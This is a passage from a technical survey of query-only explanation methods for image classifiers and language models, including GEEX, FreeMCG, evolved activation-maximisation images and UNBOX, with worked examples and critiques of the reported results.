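For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, log π is −‖z − x‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is ε / σ². The customer therefore multiplies each copy's score by its noise, divides by σ² and averages the results.

In the two-pixel network from the first section, the chicken logit at (0.8, 0.2) is 2.2 and the gradient is (3, −1). Adding noise of (0.1, 0.1) raises the logit to 2.4, and subtracting it lowers the logit to 2.0. With σ = 0.1, these two noisy copies give estimates of (24, 24) and (−20, −20), which average to (2, 2). The noise (0.1, −0.1) and its opposite likewise give an average of (4, −4). These averages are the same two estimates as in the forward-mode example, but computed from scores alone. Their mean is the true gradient, (3, −1).

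Each single result is far off because it includes the original score of 2.2, which contains no information about the gradient. Mirror sampling cancels out this score by pairing each noise pattern with its opposite.

The interference between pixels remains. If the score is roughly linear over the range of the noise, the typical error in each entry after n mirrored pairs is about ‖g‖ / √n, where ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When all d entries have the same size, the error is √(d / n) times that size. For the 224 by 224 photograph and 2,500 pairs, or 5,000 queries, the error is almost eight times as large as the entries. Reducing it to half the size of an entry would take about 1.2 million queries, eight times as many as the one-sided finite difference needs.

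Random directions therefore offer no advantage when every pixel matters equally, but they work much better when a few pixels dominate. If only 100 entries of the gradient are nonzero and all are the same size, the same 5,000 queries give an error of only a fifth of that size, so the important pixels stand out.

### GEEX

Cai and Wunder base their method, GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation), on the log-likelihood identity. They first point out that an estimated gradient saturates just as an exact one does.

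Converting probabilities to log-odds undoes the flattening caused by a sigmoid at the output. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) explains logits instead of probabilities for the same reason. But hidden units can also saturate, and converting the output cannot undo that.

GEEX deals with saturation as integrated gradients does, by following a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

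1. It draws a set of noise masks ε from a Gaussian distribution.
2. For each mask, it picks a random position α between 0 and 1 and builds the picture x′ + α(x − x′) + ε.
3. It queries the model with this picture and multiplies the score by ε / σ².
4. It averages the results and multiplies the average at each pixel by x − x′.

The noise doesn't depend on the photograph, so every explanation can use the same masks. In a one-input example, Cai and Wunder got a more accurate total by scattering single samples along the whole path than by spending the same number of queries on careful gradient estimates at a few fixed points. Scattering works better because neighbouring samples help to correct one another.

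They also prove that GEEX is complete, given enough queries, but this claim is slightly too strong. The log-likelihood identity gives the gradient of the noise-averaged score J, so the attributions add up to J(x) − J(x′), not f(x) − f(x′). The saturating score from earlier stops rising at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, GEEX would attribute about 0.88 to x, where integrated gradients attributes 1, because the noise can lower the score at x = 1 but can't raise it. A customer can measure the gap by querying the original picture and the baseline.

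Another problem is that image files can't store some of the noisy inputs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise pushes a white pixel above 1 half the time. The method needs noise that averages zero, and cutting values off at 1 shifts that average. Cai and Wunder ran the networks themselves and could feed them any numbers, but an API customer would have to use weaker noise or correct for the cut-off.

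### How GEEX compares with exact gradients

Cai and Wunder's ImageNet results in the previous section came from Inception v3, which takes 268,203 input values. They also tested small convolutional networks with 784 input values on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using the same deletion test and number of queries per explanation (5,000). The table shows the results with the baseline as the replacement. Higher scores are better.

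| Method | Access | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEEX | Queries | 0.947 | 0.935 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.910 | 0.893 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.884 | 0.840 |
| Estimated gradients alone | Queries | 0.883 | 0.838 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.865 | 0.817 |
| Random order | None | 0.309 | 0.357 |

GEEX's lead over integrated gradients is tiny. Cai and Wunder attribute it to GEEX's denser sampling of the path, so integrated gradients might well match GEEX if it used more points. GEEX's lead over RISE and LIME is larger, and it persisted when the researchers replaced pixels with random values, which removes any advantage from using the same baseline in the method and the test.

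The small networks suit GEEX because 5,000 queries provide more than six per input value. On Inception v3, the same number provides only one query per 54 input values, which helps explain why GEEX fell behind integrated gradients there. The gap narrowed as Cai and Wunder added queries.

With the blurred replacement, estimated gradients alone scored 0.38 on Inception v3, about the same as SmoothGrad's exact gradients, so saturation was probably the main cause of the low score. With random replacement values, they scored 0.73, well below SmoothGrad, which suggests that estimation error also lowered the score.

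With white-box access, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) computes integrated gradients from 50 to 300 gradient evaluations, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses 50 or 100. GEEX therefore needs 17 to 100 times as many evaluations, but a customer making ten calls a second would still finish in under nine minutes.

For the ImageNet photographs, Cai and Wunder blurred the noise masks so that neighbouring pixels changed together, which makes the noise more likely to disrupt a whole edge or texture instead of isolated pixels. But the simple form of the identity assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent, so blurred masks produce a blurred gradient. They accept this as a trade-off between usefulness and correctness, and recommend blurring the masks only for large inputs.

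### FreeMCG

A further step is to make only changes that could plausibly occur in a photograph. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, do this with a diffusion model. Their method, FreeMCG, adds noise to the photograph many times and has the diffusion model clean each copy in a single step. The results are slightly different but realistic versions of the photograph. The program then queries the classifier with each version and computes:

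average of (version − mean version) × (logit − mean logit)

The idea of using the covariance between each pixel and the logit comes from the ensemble Kalman filter, which estimates unknown quantities from a group of trial values. Kovachki and Stuart (2018) explain in *Ensemble Kalman Inversion* that ensemble methods like this replace derivatives with differences between members of the group.

For small variations, the covariance equals the gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix of the pixels. Suppose the two-pixel picture has two realistic versions, (0.7, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3), with chicken logits of 2.0 and 2.4. The formula gives (0.02, 0.02), so both pixels appear to favour "chicken" equally. The exact gradient is (3, −1). FreeMCG's answer is correct for pictures in which the two pixels always brighten together, but it doesn't show that the second pixel counts against "chicken".

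FreeMCG computes this covariance for the logit of every class. It weights the chosen class by 1 − p and every other class by −p, where p is the class's own probability. If the first of four classes is chosen and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights are 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. These are the derivatives of the chosen class's log probability with respect to the logits, and computing them requires only the probabilities. *Never look back* (2018) trains networks with an ensemble Kalman filter. It likewise calls the filter derivative-free because the filter never differentiates the network, although it does use the easily computed derivative of the final step.

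The weights add up to zero, so a constant added to every logit has no effect. A customer who receives all the class probabilities can therefore use the log probabilities in place of the logits. A list of the top five labels would not be enough.

For each saliency map, Kim and colleagues used 100 versions at each of seven noise levels, or 700 in all. This is far fewer queries than GEEX needs, because the diffusion model restricts the search to realistic changes. The customer has to supply that model. Kim's group used one trained on ImageNet for ImageNet photographs and trained another on chest X-rays to explain an X-ray classifier. A customer with unusual images may have no suitable diffusion model and too few pictures to train one.

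Kim and colleagues tested the maps with ROAD, which removes pixels in order of importance and fills the gaps with noisy values estimated from their surroundings. On a ResNet-50, FreeMCG did better than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, all of which had white-box access. RISE and SHAP did better than FreeMCG, which they say is natural because those two methods also work by removing pixels.

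FreeMCG's maps were the most stable when the input changed slightly, with an average sensitivity of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for RISE, 1.09 for plain gradients and 9.11 for SHAP. However, a map can also be stable because it depends much more on the diffusion model than on the classifier.

### Editing a photograph towards another class

Unlike RISE and SHAP, FreeMCG can show which way to change a picture. Kim and colleagues followed its gradient estimate step by step to produce counterfactuals, edited versions of a photograph that the classifier should assign to a different class. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their edits changed the classifier's answer to the intended class in 51.5% of cases, compared with 85.8% for DVCE and 61.7% for LDCE, which both use the classifier's gradients.

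In a study, 158 participants found FreeMCG's changes towards the new class much easier to see than those made by other methods. The researchers argue that the other methods often fool the classifier without altering anything a person would notice. This criticism is fair, but nearly half of FreeMCG's edits didn't change the classifier's answer to the intended class, so the edits are weak evidence of where the boundary between two classes lies.

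The method did better on chest X-rays, where Kim and colleagues changed the classifier's diagnosis from disease to "normal" in 99.2% of cases. Each X-ray took 18 steps with 100 versions per step, so at least 1,800 queries. When they edited an X-ray of an enlarged heart, the heart shrank and the ribs became clearer. They conclude that the classifier had learned to associate visible ribs with healthy patients.

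The two-pixel example suggests another explanation. If clear ribs and small hearts tend to occur together in the diffusion model's versions, the covariance assigns importance to the ribs even if the classifier doesn't use them. Sharpening only the ribs and querying the classifier would show whether it does.

*Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) also needs only queries. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and searches the compressed representation for directions that change a classifier's output on many images. It finds these directions from a single image and can turn them into saliency maps.

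### When LIME and SmoothGrad give the same answer

One gradient-based explanation method is mathematically the same as one based on edited inputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a variant of LIME for continuous inputs, called C-LIME. It makes copies of an input by adding Gaussian noise to every value, rather than by greying out superpixels. It then fits a linear model to the scores, with equal weight for every copy and no limit on the number of features.

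They proved that C-LIME's coefficients and SmoothGrad's averaged gradients converge to the same values as the number of noisy copies grows, if both use the same noise. For independent noise with standard deviation σ, the value for each feature is:

(covariance of the feature and the score) / σ²

In the saturation example, SmoothGrad's average gradient at x = 2 was about 0.16. A straight line fitted to the scores of many such noisy copies of the input has the same slope, and fitting it requires no gradients.

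For smooth numeric scores, then, taking more samples can make up for a missing gradient, though it may take many more. In Agarwal's bounds, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with ln d when gradients are available, where d is the number of inputs, and with d × ln d when they are not. These are worst-case guarantees. In practice the researchers needed far fewer samples, and about 100 noisy copies were enough for the two methods to agree. But they tested small networks with 2, 11 and 15 inputs, so their experiments give little evidence about photographs.

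The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary LIME on images, which replaces whole superpixels with grey patches. These changes are large, so their effect can differ greatly from what the gradient predicts.

### Labels and text

More queries can't recover a gradient that the output doesn't have. When an API returns only a label, SmoothGrad would give zero for every pixel, because the label stays constant except where it switches from one class to another.

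Fitting a line to noisy copies can still give a useful answer if the customer scores each copy 1 when it keeps the label and 0 when it doesn't. The result shows how each pixel affects the chance that the label stays the same under the noise. It doesn't show how the network's hidden score responds to a small change, and it depends heavily on the strength of the noise. If no copy changes its label, every pixel gets zero and the customer has to try stronger noise.

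Text can't be changed in very small steps. A customer can write "good" or "fair" in a prompt, but not a word one hundredth of the way between them. The network has a gradient with respect to the words' embeddings, but a customer can't adjust those through an API that accepts only text. The customer can delete or replace words, but this measures the effect of changing whole words rather than the gradient.

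### Explaining a substitute model

A customer can compute exact gradients on a substitute model instead of estimating those of the company's model. To get a substitute, the customer can send many pictures to the API and train a new network to give the same answers, or download several public networks for the same task and pick the one whose answers agree best with the API's. The customer then has white-box access to the substitute and can apply any method to it.

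Collecting 50,000 answers to train a substitute takes as many queries as ten GEEX explanations, but later explanations need no queries until the company upgrades its model. The terms of service may be a bigger obstacle, since some providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Whether a substitute built only for explanation counts as competing will depend on the wording. Choosing a public network as the substitute avoids the issue because the customer trains nothing on the API's answers.

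Either way, the customer has to assume that whatever matters to the substitute also matters to the company's model. Cai and Wunder prove that GEEX gives identical explanations for two models whose scores agree on every possible input. No realistic substitute meets this condition, and models with nearly equal scores can have very different gradients. For example, the scores x and x + 0.01 × sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the first has a gradient of 1 everywhere, while the gradient of the second ranges from −9 to 11.

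Integrated gradients is less fragile because its attributions add up to a difference between two scores, so for this pair the results can differ by at most 0.02. With many inputs, however, this bound applies only to the total, which two models with similar scores may divide quite differently among the pixels. Methods that depend on hidden units can give different attributions even when two models' outputs are identical, as DeepLIFT does for networks A and B from the section on saliency maps.

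Images altered to fool one classifier often fool others too, so the gradients of different networks must have something in common. This is some reason to expect a saliency map computed on a substitute model to apply to the original. But an altered image can fool both networks through a single shared weakness, which doesn't show that their gradients would rank all the pixels similarly.

Direct comparisons are less encouraging. Trędowicz and colleagues computed masks for the same photograph on two networks, and the masks overlapped by less than 15%. Kim and colleagues used FreeMCG to edit the same photographs for six ImageNet classifiers, for example to turn a cheetah into a tiger, and got visibly different results, even between two ResNet-50s that were trained differently. None of these networks was trained to imitate another, so a substitute trained on the API's outputs might do better.

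The customer can check each explanation with a few queries. If the substitute's map marks one region of a photograph, the customer can cover that region and several others of the same size, one at a time, and send each edited picture to the API. If covering the marked region lowers the score no more than covering the others, the map probably describes only the substitute.

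## Activation maximisation without gradients

Activation maximisation needs a new gradient at every step, so estimating each one by querying the model soon takes too many queries. Other search methods try several inputs, keep the ones that score highest and make new inputs from those, without estimating the model's gradient.

In the two-pixel network, the chicken logit is 2.2 at (0.8, 0.2). A customer might try (0.9, 0.1), which scores 2.6, and (0.7, 0.3), which scores 1.8, then keep the first and change it again. This works well with two pixels but gets slower with more. If the score is roughly linear, a random change to d values typically moves it only 1/√d as far as an equally large change along the gradient, and half of all random changes lower it. That fraction is about 1/443 for a 256 by 256 colour image, which has 196,608 values, and 1/64 for a generator's code of 4,096 numbers.

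### Evolving images from class scores

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images for all 1,000 of AlexNet's ImageNet classes at once. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the best image found for each class. It repeatedly picks a stored image, changes it at random and queries the network with the result. The new image replaces the stored one for every class in which it scores higher. One query can therefore improve the stored images for several classes, provided the network returns all 1,000 scores.

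"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" first evolved images from random noise, encoding each image as three numbers per pixel. After 20,000 generations, the network's median confidence in the evolved images was only 21.59%, although for 45 classes evolution produced images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

For the second encoding, they used a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Evolution changes the CPPN instead of the pixels, so one mutation can alter the whole picture. Passing the horizontal position through a bell curve makes the left half of the picture mirror the right, and passing it through a sine wave makes a pattern repeat. After only 5,000 generations, the median confidence reached 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs.

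The researchers had hoped that selecting images by AlexNet's class scores would produce recognisable objects, but people could not recognise the objects in these images. CPPNs can draw recognisable things when people do the selecting. On the website PicBreeder, where visitors choose which pictures will have offspring, people had evolved CPPN images that both they and an ImageNet network could identify.

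Many of the images made some sense to a viewer who knew the label. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" image had a grid of buttons. Such parts were often repeated, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects.

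Gradient ascent on the same network also produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence, so the lack of gradients doesn't explain the strange images. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a classifier assigns each class a region of image space much larger than the part that photographs occupy. CPPNs act as a kind of image prior by favouring symmetry and repetition, but a regular pattern can still look nothing like a photograph.

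Training on the images helped to some extent. The researchers added 9,000 of them to the ImageNet training set as a separate class, trained a new network and ran evolution again. The median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network also put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images in the added class, so it had partly learned to detect the CPPN style.

The images transferred poorly between architectures. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave 64.4% of the images the same top label, but AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet on only 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. A customer who evolves images on a public network should therefore expect the network behind an API to label most of them differently.

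### XDream: evolving a generator's code

*Gradient-free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes XDream, a method for finding pictures that strongly activate neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. To test it thoroughly, Xiao and Kreiman applied it to units in artificial networks, using only the units' activations because backpropagation is impossible in a brain.

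XDream searches the codes of a generator from the family that DGN-AM used. Each generation works as follows:

1. The generator turns 20 codes into pictures, and the program records the unit's activation for each.
2. The program picks two parents for each new code, favouring codes with high activations.
3. The new code takes a random half of its numbers from one parent and the rest from the other.
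4. The program adds random noise to half of the new code's numbers.

A code's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

exp(2 × (its activation − lowest activation) / standard deviation of the activations)

If three codes have activations of 1, 2 and 3, their chances are about 1%, 8% and 91%.

A search runs for 500 generations and uses 10,000 pictures, each requiring one query, compared with the earlier estimate of 820,000 queries for changing each number in the code separately. At 1,800 queries a minute, its queries take less than six minutes.

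For one output unit of CaffeNet, the final picture produced an activation of 72.42, while the highest activation from any of 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs was 40.55. Xiao and Kreiman chose four layers in each of seven networks and tested 100 random units in most of those layers. For the vast majority of units, the final picture produced a higher activation than the best photograph. One of the seven networks was trained on places instead of ImageNet objects, and the result held there too.

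These activations show that the search works, but the pictures can still be hard to interpret. The picture for "loudspeaker" contained features that resembled loudspeakers but no realistic object. Geirhos's experiments are also a reason for caution, because a network may process a picture that produces an unnaturally high activation differently from a photograph.

For most layers, the search worked much better with a generator than when Xiao and Kreiman evolved pixels directly. Evolving pixels matched the generators only for an early layer, whose units respond to simple patterns. Final activations usually varied by less than 10% across ten random starts, and the resulting pictures shared colours and shapes. Starting from codes for the photographs that a unit preferred raised the final activation somewhat in later layers, so 10,000 pictures were not always enough to find the maximum.

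Without noise, the genetic algorithm did slightly worse in the higher layers than two methods that estimate gradients from small changes to the code. With random noise in the activations, it did at least as well as both alternatives in every layer tested, while the simpler gradient estimate often failed to find good pictures. An API customer whose scores fluctuate may therefore do better with a method that compares many candidates than with one that relies on small differences.

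### Using XDream through an API

XDream reads the activation of a single unit, so an API customer could apply it only to the outputs, using the returned class scores instead of the pre-softmax values that Xiao and Kreiman used.

The selection rule helps here because it divides by the standard deviation, so candidates with probabilities of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00003 have the same chances of becoming parents as candidates with activations of 1, 2 and 3. But if the API rounds all three probabilities to zero, or leaves the class off its list, the program has no basis for choosing parents.

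Starting from photographs could solve this problem. Xiao and Kreiman converted photographs into codes by running them through CaffeNet, which anyone can download. A customer could do the same with 20 photographs that already receive the label "lighthouse", so that the first generation has a good chance of returning scores. But the search would need data, and it might stay close to the kinds of lighthouse in those photographs.

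### Later optimisers

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws new codes from a normal distribution centred on one code. After each round, it moves the centre towards the codes that scored best and widens the distribution along directions that have led to improvement. If raising two of the code's numbers together keeps improving the score, it samples such joint changes more often.

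Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, looked for better ways to search a 4,096-dimensional space of images using the responses of real neurons. According to Pospelov, Chertkov and colleagues (2024), in *Fast gradient-free activation maximization for neurons in spiking neural networks*, an earlier comparison of 15 evolutionary and genetic methods found that CMA did better than most, both on artificial networks and in living brains. In 4,096 dimensions, CMA's covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries, far more than 10,000 scores can determine, so its success probably doesn't depend on learning the whole matrix. Wang and Ponce used their analysis of how CMA works to design SphereCMA, which competed well with CMA.

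Pospelov and colleagues tried a different approach on a spiking network, whose units send brief pulses over time as neurons do. Their generator's code had 128 numbers, each with 64 allowed values, which gives 64¹²⁸ possible codes. No computer could store a table of the activations for every code, so they assumed the table has a simple structure.

With two numbers, for example, the table would have 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. If each entry is the product of a row factor and a column factor, 128 factors describe the whole table. A tensor train extends this to many dimensions by multiplying a chain of small matrices, one for each number in the code.

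PROTES, the tensor-train method they favoured, uses this form to store the probability of trying each code. It draws some codes, measures the unit's response to the pictures they produce, and makes the best codes more probable. It calculates this adjustment using the log-likelihood identity that GEEX also uses. The gradient it computes is with respect to its own table of probabilities, so it needs only scores from the network.

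PROTES reached final activations equal to or 10–20% higher than those of the best standard method tested, which combines CMA-ES with two other searches, and it was two to four times faster. The tests used pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels and involved reading the activations of hidden units, so they don't show how much a customer with a photograph classifier would gain.

The choice of generator affected the images more than the choice of optimiser did. Different optimisers very often found the same image, especially in early layers. When Pospelov's group switched to another generator, activations fell by 5% to 50%, depending on the layer, and many of the images had no visible structure.

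### UNBOX: searching through descriptions

*UNBOX* replaces the generator's numerical code with a written prompt. Carnemolla and colleagues use a language model to rewrite the prompt and an image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, to produce images from it. The search optimises a class probability and returns a list of words. *DEXTER*, the group's earlier method, also searches through words but requires gradients.

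The first prompt is "a picture of a random object". FLUX draws it, and the classifier returns the probability s of the chosen class. The program then calculates two numbers:

trend = s − moving average of the earlier probabilities

intensity = the larger of 0 and (0.01 − s)

The trend is "up" if it exceeds 0.0001, "down" if it is below −0.0001, and "flat" otherwise. The program also sorts the intensity into "strong", "moderate" or "micro" to indicate how large a change the language model should make. It then looks up a ready-made sentence for each combination.

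Suppose the moving average is 0.0002 and the new probability is 0.0005. The trend is 0.0003, which counts as "up", and the intensity is 0.0095, which counts as "strong". The resulting message says that confidence has improved but is still very low, and recommends strong variations in the subject and context.

Two agents, both running the language model gpt-oss:120b, use this message to revise the prompt. The feedback agent gets the current prompt and the message and suggests changes. The updater agent applies them and returns a new prompt of at most 20 words. If the score stays flat for several steps, the feedback agent is instructed to switch to a different subject or scene.

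The search also keeps two records. The first contains the last ten prompts and the feedback on each, which helps the agents avoid repeating failed ideas. The second contains every prompt that reached a probability of at least 0.01. The program splits these prompts into words, drops words such as "the" and "and", and has FLUX draw each remaining word separately. It stores the five words whose pictures score highest for the class and shows them to the feedback agent.

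The search stops when the classifier predicts the chosen class for ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 steps, and the five stored words are the explanation. Carnemolla's group give "dog sled" as an example of why one prompt isn't enough, since huskies, snow, a sled or people in winter clothing might each activate the class.

### Results on ImageNet

Carnemolla and colleagues tested *UNBOX* on 30 ImageNet classes with two classifiers, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Earlier research had linked half of the classes to spurious cues, such as a typical background. The first of three tests measures whether the five words match the class name. The second compares the words with keywords from captions of 100 training photographs per class. The third, visual grounding, measures how well the words match validation photographs of the class.

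| Test | Classifier | *UNBOX* | *DEXTER* | *WWW* | *CLIP-Dissect* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | ResNet50 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Class name | ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Training keywords | ResNet50 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Training keywords | ViT-B/16 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Visual grounding | ResNet50 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Visual grounding | ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

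Random words scored 0.03 in every test. *UNBOX* beat *DEXTER* throughout, although *DEXTER* had access to the classifier's gradients. The other two methods read activations and used a set of probing photographs.

The paper describes the class-name score as a similarity in one place and an accuracy in another. It is probably the share of classes identified correctly, because random guessing among 30 classes would give 1/30, or 0.03. If so, *UNBOX* identified about 19 classes on ResNet50 and *WWW* identified 18. The score for *UNBOX* varied between three runs with a standard deviation of 0.09, or nearly three classes, so its lead of about one class is too small to mean much.

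*WWW* clearly did better than *UNBOX* in the visual grounding test, scoring 0.66 against 0.56 on ResNet50 and 0.63 against 0.43 on ViT-B/16. Carnemolla's group say that *UNBOX* nearly closed the gap on ResNet50, and for ViT-B/16 they emphasise its lead over *CLIP-Dissect*. *WWW* did almost as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet50 in this test, which doesn't support their argument that methods based on activations become less reliable on transformers.

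*WWW* and *CLIP-Dissect* had an advantage in this test because they used the same validation photographs as their probing set. But both methods name individual units, so Carnemolla and colleagues combined the name of the class's output unit with names for four hidden units. The extra names may have put the methods at a disadvantage by obscuring a correct answer, since *CLIP-Dissect* had named nearly all of ResNet-50's output units correctly in earlier tests with ImageNet photographs.

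*UNBOX* tests versions of its method on 10 classes to find out which parts matter. With only the trend signal, the scores in the three tests were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.42. Adding the intensity signal gave 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40. Adding the stored prompts and words as well gave 0.90, 0.90 and 0.87. The stored words seem to help a great deal, but with 10 classes, an increase from 0.50 to 0.90 may mean only four more correct names. No version used the stored words without the intensity signal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method needs both.

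The words sometimes described the context instead of the object. Pictures of water, waves or sea animals activated ResNet50's "snorkel" class, and scenes of people typing activated ViT-B/16's "space bar" class even when no space bar was visible. Carnemolla's group point out that such words lower the class-name score even if they describe the classifier correctly. A low score could therefore come from either a biased classifier or a failed search.

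They list human validation among the paper's contributions, but their experiments don't include a study with people.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

A second set of tests used classifiers with known biases. The images in the Waterbirds dataset combine photographs of birds with separate backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and a classifier trained on them may rely on demographic attributes.

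For these tests, the search began with "a picture of a bird" or "a picture of a celebrity", and the thresholds that had been 0.01 were raised to 0.9. Whenever the classifier was confident about a generated picture, LLaVA, a model that describes images, wrote five short descriptions of it. The program ranked these descriptions by how often they occurred. The descriptions included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

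The researchers then used CLIP to compare the training photographs with the descriptions and mark the photographs that resembled the opposite class, such as a waterbird among branches. They retrained the classifier with DRO, which gives extra weight to the group with the worst results. The table shows the worst group's accuracy after retraining.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
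| None (ordinary training) | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| *UNBOX* | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| *DEXTER* | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| B2T, which looks for biases in the data | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Correct group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The descriptions were good enough to help with retraining. But in this comparison Carnemolla and colleagues list *UNBOX* as needing neither weights nor data, which is true only of the search for descriptions. Retraining requires the training photographs and a model that the user can train. An API customer has neither, and would get only a list of suspected biases to report to the company.

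The improvement is also only indirect evidence about the descriptions, because much of it comes from DRO. A few rough words may be enough to sort photographs into useful groups, so the high accuracy doesn't show that the classifier relies on what every word on the list describes.

### What the search needs from an API

Both classifiers in the ImageNet tests were openly available, and the researchers ran them on their own machines, so they could read the exact probability of any class, however small. *UNBOX* relies on this precision, because its intensity signal distinguishes only between probabilities below 0.01 and its trend signal responds to changes of just over 0.0001.

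Commercial APIs often hide very low scores. With Rekognition's default threshold or Cloud Vision's default limit on labels, a search that starts with a random object would usually get no score for "snorkel". Rounding to three decimals would also hide a rise from 0.0006 to 0.0009, which *UNBOX* would count as progress.

Customers of commercial services can avoid some of these problems because the services name their labels. *UNBOX* assumes that the user doesn't know the class, so recovering its name counts as a success. Someone who wants to understand the label "lighthouse" could begin with "a picture of a lighthouse" and use higher thresholds, as the Waterbirds test did. The useful result would then be the other words, such as "rock" or "sea".

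The word list also needs careful reading. In the ImageNet tests, a prompt needed a probability of only 0.01 to enter the record, so a word may reach the final five even if the classifier hardly associates it with the class. Listing each word's probability would reveal this. Each word's score also comes from a single picture, and another picture of the same word might score quite differently.

Some causes of a classifier's output are hard to name. *UNBOX* had trouble with "howler monkey", because many training photographs of howler monkeys have dense foliage with subtle textures in the background. Small changes to the prompt hardly affected the probability, so the trend signal gave the agents little guidance. If a classifier relied on a faint pattern that FLUX can't draw, no prompt would reveal it. XDream can search among patterns that nobody has named, but only those its generator can produce.

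The amount of computation is another obstacle. One step takes about 15 seconds on a system with two H100s, expensive data-centre graphics processors. A search of 1,000 steps therefore takes about 4.2 hours, and 30 classes could take up to 125 hours, although many searches stop earlier. The number of API calls is modest by comparison. Each step takes one query, plus one for each word of the prompt (at most 20) if the prompt enters the record. Running the language model and the image generator therefore accounts for most of the computation.

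### How much comes from the language model?

The language model's training data already contains a great deal about what objects look like and where they appear. It may also include ImageNet's class names, which are widely published. The model's suggestions could therefore sound right even if they had little to do with the classifier.

This can't explain how *UNBOX* recovers class names. The agents get the classifier's scores but not the name of the class, so without feedback they would do no better on average than picking one of the 30 classes at random. A score of 0.64 must come largely from the classifier's responses. But familiarity with ImageNet may have made the search easier, because the agents could try likely classes one after another. A company's private categories, such as types of damage to its own machine parts, would probably be harder to find.

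The other words are more doubtful. Once the search has reached "snorkel", the language model can add "waves" and "fish" from associations learned in training. The classifier then scores a picture of each word, which should remove suggestions that have no effect. But FLUX has learned such associations too. If it draws a person with a snorkel whenever the prompt says "reef", "reef" gets a high score whether or not the classifier responds to reefs.

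The paper's only control without feedback uses random words, which is too weak for this question. A better control would give the language model only the class name and ask for four words that often go with it. If those words matched the training keywords and validation photographs as well as the words from *UNBOX* do, the search would have added little beyond the name.

The same concern applies to Waterbirds, where the descriptions are of pictures FLUX generated. FLUX may put water around a duck because ducks usually swim. If the classifier relies on water, the word "water" should be more common in descriptions of pictures it accepted than in descriptions of those it rejected. Running *UNBOX* again on the retrained classifier would be a more direct test. If "water" stayed just as high on the list after retraining had reduced the bias, the word probably came from how FLUX draws waterbirds.

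## Explaining language models through an API

An image classifier returns a new score for the same class when a customer covers part of a photograph, but a language model returns a new text when a customer deletes a sentence from a prompt. The customer then has to turn the difference between the original and new texts into a number before using a method such as LIME or SHAP.

Words can't change by small amounts, so most methods delete whole words, phrases or sentences instead of estimating gradients. If the model samples its answers, the same prompt can also produce different answers.

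### Scoring a fixed answer

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. A customer who can obtain these numbers can delete parts of the prompt and measure how probable the original answer remains after each deletion.

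Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, "The museum is closed on Mondays" and "Tickets cost 12 euros", and asks whether a visitor can come on Monday. The model answers "Not possible", which is two tokens long.

| Prompt | First token | Second token | Whole answer | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.33 |
| Without the closing day | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
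| Without the ticket price | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.35 |

Deleting the closing day lowers the log-probability by 1.97, and deleting the ticket price lowers it by 0.02. Sampling randomness doesn't affect these numbers, because every row scores the same two tokens.

This calculation requires the API to score an answer that the customer supplies. Many APIs list only a few tokens for each position, so if the supplied answer starts with "Not" but the model starts with "Yes" after a deletion, "Not" may be missing from the list. If the API lets customers supply the start of an answer, they can request one token at a time, but a 40-token answer then takes 40 calls for each edited prompt, and the calculation still fails at the first unlisted token. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) therefore assume access to the logits of the whole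 vocabulary whenever they score a fixed answer.

### ContextCite

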